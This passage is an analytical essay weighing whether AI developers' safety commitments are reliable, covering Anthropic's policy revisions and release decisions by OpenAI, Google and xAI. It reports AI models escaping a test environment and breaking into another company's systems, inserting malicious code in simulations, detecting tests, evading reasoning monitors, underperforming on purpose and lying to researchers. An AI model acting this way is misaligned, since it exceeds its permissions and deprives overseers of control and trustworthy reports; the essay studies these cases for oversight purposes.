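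When a company has promised to disclose something, its disclosures show whether it kept that promise. The scores are therefore good evidence on whether companies publish frameworks and test results, and on whether leading developers do this better than the rest. They are weaker evidence on where other lapses are most common, because researchers can't see many of those lapses.

Compliance scores and grades show almost nothing about whether companies loosen rules just before a model reaches a threshold, because assessments every six months or so are too infrequent to establish the order of events. They also cannot separate voluntary improvement from the effect of law. Five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, and a framework earns the same grade whatever prompted the company to write it.

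The largest gap concerns pause commitments. None of the 30 indicators for the White House pledges measures whether a company held back a model, because the pledges never required it.

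## How to judge changes to the rules

Compliance scores can miss a promise that a company deletes before it falls due, so an observer also has to compare the old rules with the new ones. Four questions help with any revision:

- Did it loosen the rules or tighten them?
- Did it come while the threshold was still far off, or once a model was close?
- Did the company put something of equal force in place of what it removed?
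- Did the company state its reasons openly?

A replacement rule is as strong as the old one if it would stop the company in the same situations. By that standard, a promise to publish a report can't replace a promise to wait, however good the report is. Openness is the weakest guide to whether self-regulation is unreliable or still maturing, because a company that gives way to competition may admit it, as Jared Kaplan did. But outsiders need the company's texts and reasons to answer the other three questions.

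A change to a footnote shows how to apply these questions. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard required it to guard against. The standard had exempted only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version exempted all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. This loosened the rule eight days before Anthropic first had to meet it, and Anthropic did not replace the protection it removed. But Anthropic recorded the change and gave its reasons, saying that few employees could steal a model and that attackers were more likely to misuse one through a jailbreak.

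The explanation is plausible, but it was just as true six weeks earlier, when Anthropic issued the previous version without the exemption. Incentives explain the timing well, but so does inexperience, since staff may have found the problem only when they tried to meet the standard. A likelihood ratio of about 1.5 in favour of systematic unreliability seems fair.

### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

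Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a much larger revision. Four of its changes matter most here.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | No training or release of dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all close rivals are well protected |
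| Escape clause | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival lacks equivalent ones | No clause, because the strongest safeguards are now recommendations to the industry |
| Security against state attackers | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended to the industry |
| AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one being a model that can replace a junior researcher | One threshold, two years of progress in one |

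Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) promises a delay in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has built or is about to build a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case that its own models are safe. Anthropic must then match those competitors' protection before it continues.

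Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are all about to cross the threshold, and only one of the competitors has good safeguards. Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, and not all its competitors are careful, so it is allowed to continue.

The old commitment had an exception for such cases, and Anthropic widened it over time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor's recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that it would then press the American government to regulate.

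The wider escape clause turned an exception for emergencies into one for ordinary competition. Anthropic made the change before any model had required ASL-3, so the timing is less suspicious than the 2025 footnote's. But the company was not very open about the change. Its changelog describes eleven notable changes in that version, and the wider clause isn't one of them.

The pause was therefore already conditional by 2026, so removing it was less drastic than it first appears. Williams and Freund point out that the default still changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and must strengthen them only if competitors do so or it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because the old policy then kept the stronger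 safeguards in force and the new one does not require them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information.

The security change concerns the fourth of RAND's five levels, which would protect model weights from state-level attackers. Karnofsky's argument that some targets were impossible applies to the fifth level. Williams and Freund say instead that Anthropic retreated from some of the old commitments because it found them prohibitively costly to meet alone. More practice would not necessarily remove that cost.

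The change to the AI research threshold has the most revealing timing. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold. The remaining one applied only to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

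Anthropic partly replaced the lost duty with reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models. It had already promised these reports, and it published one that same day. Writing an affirmative case would have been far less of a burden than a pause, so avoiding that work can't fully explain the change. A company with immature methods would also want to replace a threshold it could no longer measure. But a developer that can't rule out a danger could instead assume the danger is present, as Anthropic did with biological weapons in 2025.

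Version 3.0 also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks. It no longer mentions cyberattacks, which Anthropic had previously only been assessing. Williams and Freund found no explanation for these changes in the policy. They guess that Anthropic no longer thought these risks likely to be catastrophic.

### What Anthropic added

Anthropic kept its existing protections. It also promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Each report must describe how a catastrophe could happen, what the tests found, what protections are in place and how much risk remains. Anthropic must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If its argument depends heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust,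 an independent body that helps choose the directors.

These reports have exposed some faults. The second, published in August 2026, disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers, which Anthropic had not noticed at the time, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog. The classifiers are part of ASL-3, one of the few protections that Anthropic still promises whatever its competitors do. The disclosure is therefore evidence both that Anthropic lapsed in a firm commitment and that its reporting system works.

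Outside review has also improved the reports. In a February report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. By May, METR (2026) had updated its review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and leaves out important information. Anthropic had not put any model in that category, so it accepted this criticism voluntarily.

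The other addition is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic's list of non-binding goals. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of them, launching several ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how different rules for storing data could improve its safeguards. A third, harder goal, described in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027. It built an automated system, compared the results with those of reward programmes run between April and September, and declared the goal met on 6 October.

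That result is useful and came early, but Anthropic set the goal and judged the outcome itself. Launching a research project is a much weaker achievement than reaching the security level the project is meant to make possible.

Neither addition is as strong as the old commitment to pause. Anthropic can publish a report that describes a serious risk and release the model anyway, provided it explains why. Williams and Freund expect such a report to attract less public attention than a broken promise to pause would have. But the reports also give outsiders regular information about risks that don't reach any threshold, which the pause commitment did not.

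### Four more versions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in less than five months. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a changelog, and comparing the texts shows that some changes made the policy stricter while others loosened it.

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April) | Doubling researchers' productivity no longer counts as doubling progress | – |
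| 3.2 (29 April) | – | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 (26 May) | For novel weapons, a model must be able to replace a scarce specialist, where significant help was once enough | The weapons covered include those about as destructive as COVID-19, where the old text required far worse |
| 3.4 (8 July) | The AI research threshold is harder to reach, and fewer staff are sure to see the full Risk Report | Anthropic must disclose when it removes material from the public report |

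Most of the stricter changes place little burden on Anthropic. For example, its previous report already met the new rule on disclosing redactions. The trust's power to demand a review is more substantial, because the trust could use it when management doesn't want a review.

Version 3.1 also made clear that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it. Anthropic accurately called this a clarification, since any company is already free to pause and the change adds no duty to do so.

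The AI research threshold changed twice. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if progress runs at twice the rate expected without significant help from AI and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic gives the example of a year when computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling that rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

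Version 3.4 added the requirement that progress also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate Anthropic had seen without significant help from AI. Suppose that rate was 10 units a year, and that progress without AI would now have slowed to 5. If AI raises it to 12, progress is more than twice what it would otherwise have been, which satisfies the April test but not the July test, which requires 20. Anthropic says it wants to detect AI progress that feeds on itself, and that a steady or slowing trend doesn't show this even when AI contributes a great deal. This reason is coherent, but the change still made the threshold harder to reach.

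It also came when the measurement was close to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from figures in the private version of the Risk Report, just short of the required 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

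Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from METR's work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, read the published findings and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

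On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It did so in an amendment to its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

Version 3.0 had come less than nine months earlier. The old policy required Anthropic to provide security against state attackers once a model reached a very similar threshold, and to pause if it could not. That requirement might not have applied yet, because it depended on what a particular model could do, while the November declaration relies on a forecast. Even so, Anthropic removed it shortly before it was likely to matter.

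The declaration fits Karnofsky's defence of the new policy. He had warned that attaching a pause to a threshold gives a company a reason to deny reaching it. After Anthropic removed the pause, it declared the threshold met before any single model had clearly crossed it. The policy change may not be the only reason for this candour, since a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble.

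Anthropic then went further than its policy required. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could catch up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In an essay that day, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the company's recent voluntary steps as ones it hopes to "formalize over time" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The pause is therefore evidence about the company's conduct rather than its commitments, because the company can end it without breaking a rule.

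### The dispute over the pause commitment

Karnofsky thinks it was better to revise the policy before a pause came due, because waiting would have forced Anthropic to choose between stopping alone and finding a reason to say its models were less capable than they were. Anthropic added that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

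Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first, mainly because dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favourably after studying the text. They had never thought a pause very likely, so they saw its removal as a smaller loss than other critics did. They also valued the new reports, especially the coverage of internal models, which can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses them.

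They mainly argue that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and pause, which would leave it behind its competitors. It could keep the commitment but use the escape clause to avoid pausing, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and offer something else. They prefer the third because they think a company should be honest about what it will do.

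The argument works against a promise that Anthropic was certain to break, but Anthropic could have kept a smaller one, such as a fixed one-month delay whenever a model crosses a threshold. Williams and Freund themselves suggest less demanding commitments that Anthropic could have made alone, including a minimum number of staff for its safety goals and board approval before it releases models above a certain level. The race with competitors is a weaker explanation for why Anthropic omitted even these.

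Other critics object less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had described the old one. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz say that Anthropic employees had presented the pause as binding. In their view, people trusted the company, defended it or joined it partly because of a promise that it now describes as flexible.

The escape clause was in the published policy, so a careful reader could have known that the pause was conditional. But the clause was in a footnote, and the policy's opening sentence called it a public commitment. Karnofsky describes the old pledges to pause as "implied", which understates that sentence. Williams and Freund, who broadly accept Anthropic's reasons for the change, agree that the company gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

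This matters for the case from incentives because a promise can benefit a company before the company has to keep it. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its reputation for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. If the pause was one of those practices, Anthropic benefited from promising it for more than two years, then withdrew the promise as the time to keep it approached. Anthropic also lost trust by doing so, and people may discount its next promise. It was open about its reasons for the revision, but it had been less open about how firm the original promise was.

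Mowshowitz has also criticised the new system in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the August edition. He approves of Anthropic estimating both its total risk and the risk it adds to what competitors already create. But he finds it odd to leave cyberattacks out of the main risks, and complains that Anthropic several times concedes a version of his objections without changing its conclusions.

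### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI added its escape clause in April 2025, about six months after Anthropic widened its own. The clause loosened the framework, because the first version, from 2023, had no such exception. OpenAI added it three months before first releasing a model it treated as High for biological risk. OpenAI published the clause and attached conditions that preserve part of the old rule's force.

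Those conditions are stricter than Anthropic's were. For example, OpenAI has to wait until a rival releases a dangerous system, while Anthropic could act on a forecast that a rival was about to build one. The weakest condition is that lower safeguards must not meaningfully raise overall risk. A company can almost always argue that one more dangerous model adds little risk when another is already available, and several companies could each make that argument in turn.

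OpenAI was under greater pressure when it was rewriting the whole framework in August 2026. Astra was close to a Critical rating, and OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The timing fits both main readings. After the break-in, OpenAI had a reason to strengthen rules that had failed, but with Astra so close to Critical, it also had a reason to weaken rules that might delay a release.

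The wording of a rule change matters more than its announcement. A new text that keeps both pause commitments for Critical models and makes the standard for safeguards more precise would favour the growing-pains explanation. One that lets management decide whether to halt development would favour the incentives explanation. OpenAI was still rating models as Critical in November, but it could keep that label while changing the duties attached to it.

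Google DeepMind took a similar position on competitors before OpenAI did. In its February 2025 framework, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted them too. Anthropic took much the same position a year later.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened their pause commitments. The finding shows the direction of the changes, but not whether each company acted as a threshold approached or offered something in return. Those questions matter in Meta's case because the institute also credited it with a more detailed framework and more testing, so Meta improved its description of the risks while weakening its promise to stop.

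### Which features of the revisions favour a reading

Frequent revision is weak evidence of why a company changes its rules. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. A company that was learning quickly might do this, but so might one that was adjusting its rules until they no longer constrained it. Most clarifications also fit both explanations, as does a company's statement that its old rule was unrealistic.

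The agreement among the four companies is more informative. Suppose a leading developer has a 70% chance of weakening its pause commitment in this period if self-regulation is systematically unreliable, and a 40% chance if it is still maturing. The second figure is fairly high because companies often promise too much in first drafts. One weakened commitment has a likelihood ratio of 1.75, and four independent ones would have a ratio of about 9 (1.75⁴ ≈ 9.4).

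But the four decisions weren't independent. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and several made their own safeguards depend on what competitors did. Williams and Freund warned that others might use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to lower their commitments. If one company's retreat made the others likely whether self-regulation is systematically unreliable or still maturing, the combined ratio could be little more than 1.75. A ratio of about 3 seems reasonable, and it favours systematic unreliability.

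The timing of changes also matters, mainly in Anthropic's case. Anthropic dropped its junior-researcher threshold two weeks after saying it could barely rule out having met it, and raised its remaining AI research threshold when its measured acceleration was close to the limit. Staff look hardest at a rule when it is about to apply, so one such change would be weak evidence that a company was avoiding the rule. Two within five months are harder to attribute to the ordinary discovery of faults, though Anthropic later declared the remaining threshold met, which reduces the suspicion that it was trying to avoid doing so.

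None of this separates systematic unreliability from the cost-dependent reading, which also predicts that companies will abandon expensive promises as they come due. Anthropic's additions to its policy do help separate them. The company kept its ASL-3 protections, which have a continuing cost, and added regular reports, more outside scrutiny and public goals that it has begun to meet. If incentives defeated every kind of commitment, a company rewriting its policy under pressure would have had little reason to add these. The additions are about as likely on the growing-pains reading as on the cost-dependent one, but only the cost-dependent reading also led us to expect that the pause would be the commitment Anthropic dropped.

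## How to judge release decisions

Release decisions are better evidence of how much a safety rule matters to a company than changes to the rule's text. A company usually loses nothing immediately by rewriting a rule, but when a finished model conflicts with one, it has to delay the launch, change the model or find a way around the rule.

To judge such a case, a reader needs the text of the rule, the facts of the release, the company's defence and an estimate of what the company would have given up by complying. Interested parties supplied most of the evidence in the cases below. The evidence for the three alleged breaches comes mainly from Gallagher's account for the Midas Project, which looks for violations. Both cases of restraint involve OpenAI, which is also the source of much of what outsiders know about them.

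### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed clause

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. If OpenAI's own staff will use a High model on a large scale, the company's framework requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning harmful actions the model takes on its own initiative, in addition to the usual protections. Gallagher reports that OpenAI announced the "associated safeguards" in the introduction to the model's safety report, but conceded on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

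OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It also said it had no robust way to measure that ability.

The text of OpenAI's framework gives the company some support, but not much. A table lists harms in one column and required safeguards in another. According to the harms column, a model with High cyber skills and long-range autonomy might get past OpenAI's own monitoring, but the safeguards column doesn't make autonomy a condition for requiring safeguards. Elsewhere, the framework lists a lack of autonomy among the claims OpenAI can make to show that a misaligned model would be safe. So if OpenAI thought the model lacked autonomy, it should have argued this with evidence, which is difficult without a good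 test.

Outside critics mostly rejected the defence. Gallagher cites Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who both found the clause clear. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the clause "doesn't look ambiguous to me", according to Fortune (2026). The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already ranked first worldwide in tests of autonomous work. It argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release.

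OpenAI had time to do that. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the framework in April 2025 as underspecified, especially on misalignment. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* that by December OpenAI was already assuming its new models could reach that level.

Clarifying the clause would have taken a few sentences and perhaps brought a day of bad publicity. Following the critics' interpretation would have required more, since OpenAI would have needed a convincing system for monitoring its own agents. OpenAI's later spending on monitoring suggests that the cost would have been moderate.

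The dispute may well have started with unclear wording, as people who think self-regulation is still maturing would expect. But OpenAI noticed the problem before the launch, chose the interpretation that let the company proceed, and relied on the model lacking an ability that OpenAI couldn't measure. A likelihood ratio of about 1.5 in favour of systematic unreliability seems fair.

### An old evaluation for a new Deep Think

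Google has committed in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done more safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

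Her inference is plausible but unproven. The two test scores also exaggerate the improvement, because Deep Think gets more reasoning time than the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro, and that helps with puzzles. The previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer comparison. And skill at abstract puzzles doesn't show that a model is better at building weapons.

Still, Google's first answer doesn't settle whether it followed the rule, which covers a material increase in performance whether or not the underlying model is new. The second answer could settle it, because if Google ran suitable tests before the launch, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the model and only been slow to publish the results. But outsiders can't check whether Google ran such tests.

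Google could have complied easily. It had a model card ready within seven days, so it could have delayed the release by a week or published a short summary of the extra tests. Google is also an experienced developer, so immaturity is a weak explanation. If Google skipped the tests, the case would favour systematic unreliability by perhaps 2 to 1 over either alternative, because an experienced company should also keep an easy promise if compliance depends on how burdensome it is. Since Google may have run the tests, 1.3 to 1 is more reasonable.

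### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's rule was much clearer. The company published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version that August, six months after the deadline it had accepted at Seoul. The new version barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure.

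One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do.

A company could reasonably decide that a test of honesty in conversation is a poor way to judge a coding tool. But xAI had finished writing the rule only a week earlier and could have included an exemption for coding tools. Adding one would have taken almost no effort, whereas retraining the model to lie less might have taken weeks.

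xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. Gallagher calls this figure an honesty rate, but she also places it just below the threshold, which makes sense only if it is the share of answers in which the model lied. On that interpretation the release complied with the rule, though narrowly. If the test had 1,000 questions, the margin of error from sampling alone would be about three percentage points either way, so a repeat could easily have put the model over the limit. A limit of 50% is also a weak safety standard, because it permits a model that lies under pressure almost half the time.

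xAI was new to safety frameworks, so the growing-pains reading can explain the late publication and perhaps a badly chosen test. It has more trouble with the Grok Code Fast 1 release, because xAI had a number, a limit and a score far above the limit. The episode favours systematic unreliability by about 2 to 1. Since xAI had also released Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had promised, some of this evidence may concern xAI more than the industry.

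### How OpenAI delayed Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then stopped many of its internal models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It also paused for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. The pause covered some of the training for Astra, OpenAI's next leading model, although Astra had not taken part in the break-in.

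When OpenAI warned on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it also paused any internal Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model that involved tools. OpenAI attributes the separate two-week pause to the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run, for future versions of Astra, until 28 August. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold when it announced the rating.

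The public release therefore came 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI had not announced a launch date, so the exact length of any delay is unclear. Without the warning, the company might have released Astra in mid-August or needed most of those weeks anyway. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official confirmed that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release. So there probably was a delay, but it is unlikely to have lasted much longer than a month.

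Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber risk. OpenAI said from the start that it would eventually release Astra, so the delay only postponed its income from the model.

### What the delay cost

OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Engineers had to check each type of research separately before it could resume, starting with safety research. Many types had to wait while staff moved them to more secure systems.

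The 20% overhead for monitoring applies only to the work OpenAI monitors. If that work used a third of all the computing power OpenAI uses to run models, monitoring would add about 7% to the total (0.2 × 1/3). OpenAI later extended similar monitoring to most customers' use of Astra with tools, which it also described as a significant expense.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt customers' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI initially limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, Astra completed 92% of requests to write a trial exploit for users with special access and 2.4% for everyone else.

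OpenAI's rival Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, two days before Astra, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a post on a personal blog. Some customers may have chosen it because Astra wasn't available, but nobody has shown how many. Anthropic also reserved its Mythos 5.1 model for selected organisations. Customers who wanted unrestricted cyber abilities therefore couldn't simply switch to Anthropic, so OpenAI risked losing fewer of them by imposing restrictions.

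OpenAI also had self-interested reasons to slow down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, counted at least three escapes by OpenAI's test agents in three weeks. A company whose agents have just attacked another business needs to secure its systems whatever its framework requires, because another incident could lead to lawsuits, regulation or the loss of its own secrets.

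The order of events supports this explanation for some of the delay. In the week of 7 August, before OpenAI announced the possible Critical rating, an employee told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI would probably have paused for two weeks even without a framework, so by Downs and colleagues' standard the framework required little in that case. The monitoring of all Astra's work with tools is better evidence that the framework changed what OpenAI did, because OpenAI added it in response to the possible Critical rating.

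OpenAI also deserves some credit for the rating itself. Its experts had tested Astra on targets including a browser and an operating system. In the browser test, Astra took 29 hours to break into a version that lacked some protections and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. But the outside testing firm Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A company that wanted to avoid the rating could have argued that the evidence fell short of the "many" hardened systems in the definition. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was proud that the company was erring on the side of caution.

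OpenAI deserves limited credit for this, because it chose when to make the decision. It confirmed the Critical rating once it was ready to call its safeguards sufficient. By then, the rating would no longer delay the launch for long.

### Whether Astra met the Critical standard

Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified a Critical standard for safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it did not. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in mid-August that a new version was still in preparation, and OpenAI cited the existing framework when it released Astra in September.

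OpenAI did say that the safeguards had to robustly prevent attackers from using Astra against hardened systems, and quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. This could count as a Critical standard, but it describes an aim without giving a success rate that the safeguards must reach. The public summary in the system card doesn't set out a separate Critical standard. The internal version contains more detail, which OpenAI withheld partly because it could help attackers.

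*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) notes that OpenAI's first framework barred the release of any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. The later version replaced that limit with the vaguer "sufficiently minimize" test, which OpenAI's leaders decided Astra had met.

The evidence on misuse was fairly good. In a test without the filters and monitors that surround the model in normal use, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Astra's refusal rate alone wouldn't stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be about 83% (1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 0.83). But four private firms attacked the complete system and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

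The evidence on misalignment was more mixed. OpenAI built a test, modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, that let a model attack nearby systems instead of solving its assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated challenges in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra behaved maliciously in 60 of 499 runs (12%), for example by trying to slip harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, the number of malicious runs fell to 2 of 500.

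Those attacks happened in simulations, and Astra often considered that it might be in one, so the institute couldn't say how the model would behave with real targets. The reassuring results are uncertain for the same reason. Apollo Research, which had three days to test for deception, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

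OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra could better control the written reasoning that monitors read, and it could underperform in tests undetected when researchers told it to. OpenAI still released the model because it considered Astra better aligned overall and regards alignment as the main protection against this kind of harm.

That judgement may have been right. A skeptic can still point out that OpenAI released its first Critical model before writing the update it had expected to write, using a standard without numbers, while one of its main protections was weakening. Astra's release fits a charitable interpretation of the framework, but a strict reader would have wanted OpenAI to publish the Critical standard first and then show that the model met it.

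This whole episode was perhaps 70% likely if self-regulation is still maturing, because we would expect a company learning from an accident to slow down and build better protection. It might have been 45% likely if self-regulation is systematically unreliable, since the delay was short and public pressure was intense. Dividing the second probability by the first gives about 0.65, which modestly favours the view that self-regulation is still maturing.

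### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites reports that the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

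Dropping a model is a stronger step than delaying one, and people expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without help. The word "quite" suggests a fairly close call, though it could be tactful. xAI had released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score barely inside its limit, whereas OpenAI apparently withheld a model that narrowly missed its own.

But OpenAI could do without this model. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, so customers waited perhaps a month or two longer for an improvement. The work on GPT-6.1 Astra may also have helped OpenAI build its successor.

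The flaws would have been bad for business too, because companies that let an agent use their email and files don't want it to lie about its work or open applications without permission. Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra could have damaged sales of OpenAI's other agents, especially so soon after the Hugging Face break-in. A model that behaves as its customers want but could help a stranger build a weapon would be a harder test of self-regulation, because the people at risk aren't the ones paying for it.

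To judge how firm the bar was, outsiders would also need to know the pass mark, when OpenAI set it and how GPT-6 Astra had scored on the same tests. Without that information, they cannot tell whether the decision reflects a rule that OpenAI will apply to every model or a sensible judgement about one disappointing product.

The shelving is still some evidence of restraint, but it isn't independent of the Astra delay, because the same company made both decisions within two months, under the same public scrutiny. For someone who already knows about the delay, a ratio of about 0.75 seems reasonable.

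### Sorting the cases by cause and cost

The ratios in the table compare systematic unreliability with growing pains, so a figure above 1 favours unreliability.

| Case | Most likely cause | Cost of complying | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Unclear wording, which OpenAI interpreted in its own favour | Very low to clarify the rule, moderate to add safeguards | 1.5 |
| Deep Think update | Incentive to launch quickly, if Google skipped the tests | Low, at most about a week | 1.3 |
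| xAI's late framework and Grok Code Fast 1 | Some inexperience, but mainly incentive | Low for the framework or an exemption, moderate for retraining | 2 |
| Astra delay and release | New safeguards after an accident, and public pressure | Moderate, probably a few weeks and extra computing power | 0.65 |
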